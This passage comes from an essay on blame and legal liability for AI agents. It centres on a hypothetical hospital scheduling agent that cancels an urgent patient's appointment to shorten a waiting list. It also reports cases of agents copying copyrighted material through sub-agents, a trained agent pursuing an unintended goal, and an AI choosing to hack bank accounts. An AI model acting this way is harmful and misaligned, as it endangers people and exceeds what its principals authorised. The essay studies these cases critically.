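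On Morgan's Care Account, whether the agent is excused depends on how its concern for the patient showed in its actions. An agent that cared about her might have first looked for another slot to free, or at least asked her doctor, but this one did neither. Care might excuse an agent whose intention was neutral or bad, but not one that also cared too little.

The Character Account is the only one that could excuse the agent in version 2. Holly Smith's version does excuse it, because wanting a short waiting list isn't a reprehensible motive. But this replaces the defence "it didn't intend to avoid wrong" with "it didn't intend anything bad", and Sliwa's cheating student is a counterexample to the second defence. In Brandt's version, the agent probably has no excuse, because someone who knowingly endangers a patient to meet a target seems to have a defect of character, namely indifference to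 her safety.

None of the accounts gives a reason to blame the optimiser in version 4. The Character Account reaches this result rather awkwardly, because if an objectively wrong act is excused whenever it shows no defect of character, anything without a character is always excused. It would be better to say that the optimiser can't do wrong at all, which is what Sliwa says of an exempt agent. Either way, the optimiser is blameless because of the kind of thing it is, and no account excuses a capable agent simply because it had no good intention.

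### When nobody knows what the system could do

In practice, the judge may be unable to tell whether the agent in version 2 was capable of forming a good intention. The cancellation itself is poor evidence. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 that the agent can form intentions to protect patients. As before, a capable agent has such an intention 55% of the time, an agent with the intention cancels 5% of the time, and an agent without it cancels half the time, whether or not it is capable. The cancellation changes her probabilities like this:

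| Possibility | Before the cancellation | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Not capable of such an intention | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Capable, but didn't have it | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Capable, and had it | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The wrong has made it more likely that the agent is exempt. If she relied on this kind of evidence alone, enough cancelled urgent appointments would convince her that the agent couldn't help it, and the worst agents would be the most likely to be excused. We don't make this mistake with a careless clerk, because we have other evidence that clerks can be careful.

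Sliwa explains how we use this sort of background knowledge to judge people's excuses. If Jill punches Samantha and pleads that she slept ten minutes less than usual, we reject the plea because hardly anyone is that sensitive to lost sleep. If Bertha thrives on five deadlines at once, we don't accept overwork as her excuse, although we might accept it from someone else. We start from what we know about people in general and revise it as we get to know the individual. Nobody has a comparable starting point for a new AI system, which may summarise a thousand records without a mistake and then miss something any receptionist would notice.

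The judge should therefore look for evidence of capacity in what the agent did well. If it has ever turned down a way of shortening the list because of a patient's condition, and kept to that decision while it finished the job, it can probably form the right sort of intention. One clear success may be better evidence of what it can do than a dozen failures. Other runs of the same model are also evidence. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a few of the agents set limits on what they would do, which makes it harder to claim that the model was incapable of such restraint. This doesn't show that each of the other agents could have done the same, because their runs contained different text.

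She can give a conditional verdict even if she never finds out whether the agent could have formed an intention to protect the patient. If it could have, it wronged the patient and has no excuse, unless she finds a usual one, such as deception that it couldn't have detected. If it couldn't have, it harmed the patient without wronging them. The missing intention doesn't excuse the agent in either case. This verdict is more useful than a vague compromise in which the agent is half to blame, because new evidence about the agent's capacities would show which half of the verdict to keep.

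The uncertainty matters most for responses that morally criticize the agent itself. Resenting it makes sense only if it could have shown the patient better regard, and punishing it because it deserves punishment assumes even more. The hospital shouldn't treat an apology from the agent as settling what anyone owes the patient. If the agent is exempt, it owes her no apology and can't give one on behalf of the people who do.

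Other responses are appropriate either way. The hospital should get the patient treated as quickly as possible and tell her truthfully what happened. It should take away the agent's power to cancel appointments, check whether it has cancelled other urgent ones, and keep the logs. Its engineers can retrain the agent without deciding whether it deserved correction, as parents do when they correct a small child. They can also require it to explain its decisions. Tollon discusses Daniel Tigard's proposal for "technological answerability", under which a system would recognise when people want an answer and provide one. The agent might identify the record it relied on, for example, without giving a moral justification. Tollon warns that companies could use satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems in a system's design.

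An exemption would also be a strong reason not to give the agent its old job back, even though people often defend a machine by saying that it couldn't have known better. Nobody would let a sleepwalker drive an ambulance just because his accidents weren't wrongs. If the agent can't treat a patient's condition as a reason, the hospital can't rely on it to notice the next referral letter that nobody has labelled. Semler goes further, arguing that delegating moral decisions to such systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable, because a decision that should have been somebody's moral action becomes mere behaviour. A hospital that doesn't accept this could still let the agent propose changes to the list, as long as a person who can understand what a cancellation would do to a patient decides whether to make it.

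## Who answers for the harm

The patient has suffered lasting damage, and she will want to know who wronged her, who owes her an explanation and who will pay for her care. Judging the scheduling agent answers these questions only in part. The answers depend mostly on what people did, because people gave the agent its instruction, tools and calendar access.

### What the verdict leaves open

Suppose the judge excuses the agent in version 1 because it saw the false label "routine". That excuse attributes the wrong to the label, which somebody typed. Somebody also decided that the agent could cancel appointments without opening the letters. These people had their own obligations, so the judge has to ask whether each did wrong and, if so, whether they have an excuse. A nurse who mistyped the label at the end of a double shift may have one, but a manager who let the agent rely on the labels despite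 knowing that one in fifty was wrong probably doesn't.

Exempting an AI system from blame leaves people with even more to answer for. A hospital can do wrong by running the simple optimiser in version 4 on a list of sick patients, even though the optimiser itself can't do wrong. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, draw on the innocent-agent doctrine, a legal rule under which an adult who gets a small child to steal is guilty of the theft. The adult intends the crime, whereas the hospital was at worst careless, but neither is excused because the child or the optimiser was incapable of wrongdoing, and if anything that incapacity is a reason they should have known better.

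If the agent in version 2 was capable of doing better, it has no excuse, but its blame doesn't reduce the hospital's. When two burglars rob a house together, neither is less guilty because of the other. A hospital that told the agent to shorten the list and never checked how it did so was careless, whatever the agent intended. Hilbert's layers of human intention, from investors to users, are a useful list of people who might be to blame.

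A system may do harm even when everyone has taken proper care. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, since it seems unfair to blame the system's owner, user or programmer. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer 2021) explains that these people may not have intended or foreseen any wrong, and may have had no control over the system once it was running. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus replies that users are responsible insofar as they knowingly run a risk. That closes much of the gap, since any hospital that runs an agent on its waiting list knows the agent will sometimes make mistakes. But it isn't always wrong to run a small risk for a good reason, as surgeons do. The patient might therefore be harmed without anyone wronging her, and still have a good claim to compensation.

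### Could the system apologise or pay?

An agent that did wrong would seem to have a duty to apologise and make amends, even if it has an excuse. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current language models can ask for forgiveness or receive it.

A person who apologises normally accepts the wrong as her own and undertakes not to repeat it. The run that cancelled the appointment has ended, and a new run that reads the log and writes a moving letter is rather like a new clerk apologising for her predecessor. A promise to do better also means little from an agent that can't change its own weights. The agent could still deliver an apology from the hospital if somebody with the authority to apologise had decided to do so.

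The agent can make repairs more easily in one respect, because it can search for the earliest available slot. But it has no money to pay for the patient's care. Altehenger and Menges quote a proposal by Christian List that AI systems should be backed by assets, financial guarantees or insurance, so that a system or its legal representatives can pay fines and compensation. This would help the patient, and nobody would have to prove that the agent did wrong before paying her. But the money would still come from people, so the agent would not be making amends.

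### Law without machine intentions

Many legal rules make liability depend on what someone intended or knew. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin say that present AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, so such rules could give immunity to anyone who uses these programs. A hospital could then escape some kinds of liability by replacing its clerks with software. Ayres and Balkin think nobody should owe a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a person.

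They would adapt two methods that courts already use:

- **Ascribed intention.** The law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The law on deliberate injuries already does this for injuries that someone knows are practically certain.
- **Objective standards.** The law would compare what people did with what reasonable people would have done, whatever they had in mind. Those who design, maintain and use a program would have to take reasonable care, and more than that in work where the law already expects more of humans, such as managing a client's money.

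Ayres and Balkin argue that when the law considers people's states of mind, it does so mainly to protect their freedom. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Without this rule, people might be afraid to say things the public ought to hear. A chatbot has no such freedom to protect, and fear of a lawsuit won't silence it. So if a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to someone, Ayres and Balkin would treat it like a defective product. The court would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training text, filtering the output and testing for errors. A warning to users wouldn't make up for careless design. Someone who prompted a chatbot for defamatory material about a public figure, regardless of whether it was true, and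 then published it would count as acting with malice.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal hardly depends on their premise that AI programs lack intentions, because a court can ask whether the hospital took reasonable care without deciding whether the agent had a plan. For the same reason, if a court ascribes an intention to the agent, that is no evidence that the agent had one. In version 2, a court might presume that the agent intended the patient's decline, and use that presumption to decide who pays, even if tests showed that the agent only foresaw the decline.

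In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without giving the system any legal status of its own.

Mukherjee and Chang instead use the system's behaviour as evidence about people. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy masses of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user asked only for something lawful, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool. To find out who was at fault, Mukherjee and Chang treat the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care that someone ought to have taken. They then map how developers, deploying companies and users influenced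 the outcome, and divide the fault among them.

Goal-directedness is the weakest of these three kinds of evidence, because a trained system may pursue an aim that nobody gave it, as the CoinRun agent did. If the scheduler relentlessly shortens the list, this may show only that its developers tested it too little, not that they wanted urgent patients to lose their appointments. A missing safety feature is better evidence of human fault. If the scheduler could cancel an urgent appointment without asking anyone, somebody either decided to allow that or never considered it.

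In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that holding people liable won't be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. They propose a new legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would carry a secure digital certificate, so a court could trace it to the company and its owners. A patient whose appointment was lost somewhere across several runs could then sue the company without working out which run was at fault. The owners might also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

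Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to influence the AI systems that run them. A system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and damages would reduce both, so it would have a reason to take precautions even if it weren't conscious and didn't care about the law. But a system that takes precautions only to avoid damages intends to avoid liability, not wrongdoing, and it would have no such reason if it expected nobody to find out about the harm. The patient would also get nothing from an A-corp that had run out of money, unless the law required it to carry insurance.

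In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither a necessary nor a sufficient solution. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An A-corp would have human owners, but AI systems would do much of what those officeholders do.

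### California's bar on the autonomy defence

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *AB 316*, which created the section, became law on 13 October 2025, according to its published text. EPIC, a privacy organisation, gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, referred to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

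The act removes a defence, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. If the patient sued in California, the hospital couldn't defend itself by saying the agent had cancelled her appointment on its own. It could still argue that she would have got worse anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, or that the clinic which mislabelled her record should share the blame.

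It may be hard to separate the forbidden argument from the permitted one about foreseeability. *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, notes that learning systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers can't foresee. A defendant could therefore use much of the same evidence about the system's independence to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. This might be fair if nobody could have foreseen the harm. But a hospital that lets an agent cancel any appointment can foresee that the agent may cancel the wrong one, even if the hospital can't predict which.

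### Is there any point in blaming a machine?

Altehenger and Menges separate two questions that people easily confuse: whether an AI system deserves blame, and whether blaming it has a point. Their argument for the second is roughly this:

1. Blame has several valuable functions.
2. If it would still serve enough of them when directed at some kind of thing, we have a reason to blame things of that kind, though other reasons may outweigh it.
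3. It would still serve enough of them when directed at AI systems.
4. So we have a reason to blame AI systems.

Altehenger and Menges don't count giving wrongdoers the suffering they deserve among the uses of blame. They doubt that this is valuable and that blame could hurt present systems, but they think a system might one day learn from blame, as it learns from other feedback. Blame is also useful to the people who express it. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, pedestrians can stand up for themselves, show one another which rules they care about, discuss how cars should behave, and change how much they rely on this one. The car doesn't need to understand the blame for this to work, just as people still condemn American slaveholders who are no longer alive to hear it.

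Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming the innocent is usually unfair because it hurts them, so the objection that it is unfair to blame a car that isn't blameworthy is much weaker if nothing hurts the car.

The comparison with slaveholders is less helpful than it looks. The slaveholders can't answer for what they did, but they did wrong, and people are protesting that wrong. If the car is exempt, it hasn't wronged anyone, so a protest that it did would be mistaken. The pedestrians' legitimate complaint is against whoever set the car's priorities or failed to check them. It also makes sense to stop relying on the car, but people stop relying on a wobbly ladder without blaming it. The argument therefore seems to support criticising the car's priorities and taking it off the road more than it supports blaming the car.

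The strongest objection is that blaming a machine may distract people from the real culprit. Altehenger and Menges accept that this worry is valid and make three replies. First, they claim only that there is a reason to blame AI systems, and they allow that this danger may outweigh it. Second, sometimes there is no human culprit. Third, people sometimes need to respond on the spot, for example to show solidarity with a victim, when the designer isn't there. These replies save the argument, but they leave open how serious the danger is, and some experiments suggest it is considerable.

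*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants, about harms in driving, medicine and war to which a human and a machine had both contributed. In the third study, the more participants blamed one of the two, the less they blamed the other. Stuart and Kneer cite their own earlier research, in which blaming an AI system reduced the blame people placed on its owners, users or designers. People often seem to treat blame as a fixed amount, although it isn't one. A hospital could therefore escape some of the blame by encouraging the patient to be angry with the scheduler.

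### How people judge machines

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people treat a robot's ignorance the same way as a person's. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Many people became seriously ill if the season was dry, and nobody did if it was rainy. Participants rated how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

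Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Leaving aside variation due to the other factors, knowledge explained about 22% of the variation in blame, compared with about 4% for whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot. Participants thought the act about equally wrong whoever did it, but blamed the robot somewhat less. They were also quite willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution. When offered the more cautious description that Jarvis "had information" about it, they didn't prefer that wording for the robot any more than for the man.

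César Hidalgo describes a different pattern in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. His team ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same events, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave, attributed either to a human or to a machine. His article gives no exact sample sizes or effect sizes. The team then used how harmful and how intentional people thought each act was to model how wrong they found it. Judgements of humans depended largely on harm multiplied by intention, so a harmful accident didn't seem very wrong, while judgements of machines depended almost entirely on harm. People were therefore less forgiving of machines than of humans after an accident, especially one that injured somebody.

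If Hidalgo is right, people don't treat a machine's lack of intention as much of an excuse. This finding doesn't directly contradict Stuart and Kneer, who varied what Jarvis knew, not what he intended. But it is a reason not to generalise from either set of stories.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied who decided to do harm. Their participants, from Britain and the United States, read about a human and an AI system whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts, and rated the blame for each from 0 to 100. Roughly 50 to 85 people judged each version, with these average results:

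| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack, and it did | 47 | 87 |
| The human asked the AI for money, and it chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI told the human to hack, and the human did | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asked the human for money, and the human chose to hack | 26 | 94 |

When one party asked only for money and the other chose to hack, participants put most of the blame on the one who chose to hack, whether human or AI. But an AI that obeyed an order to hack got far less blame than a human who did the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less free to refuse. That is closer to a partial exemption than an excuse, because it concerns what the AI could do rather than what it intended.

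Ratings of the user also changed even though the user's conduct hadn't. In another study, when Carro and Lagnado described the AI that chose to hack as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. In a real dispute, a company might reduce the blame on the people involved just by describing its system as several components.

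These experiments suggest that people often blame a machine less if it didn't know about the harm or was following orders. None of them tests whether people excuse a machine for lacking an intention to *avoid* wrongdoing. When Jarvis doesn't know about the pollution, he has the ordinary excuse of ignorance, which a robot with excellent intentions could also have. A better experiment would compare two robots that know the fertiliser is dangerous and don't want to pollute anything. One plans to keep it away from the water, but a valve breaks, while the other has no such plan. If people think lacking the intention excuses harm, they should blame the second robot no more than the first. Sliwa's account implies that they should blame the second robot more, if it could have made such a plan.

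Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether the second robot has an excuse. People's reactions are some evidence, since Sliwa's own argument relies on how we react to particular cases, but they can depend on things that have nothing to do with what an agent deserves. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, participants blamed the robot *less* when people became ill than when rain prevented the illness. The robot's act and knowledge were the same both times, and rain can't make a robot more blameworthy. Stuart and Kneer think that once there are victims, people may look for a human to hold responsible and so play down the robot's part. If so, the lower rating doesn't show that people thought the robot had an excuse. Stuart and Kneer also warn that a system that learned from such reactions might come to prefer riskier actions, which is a problem for the idea that machines could improve by learning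 from blame.
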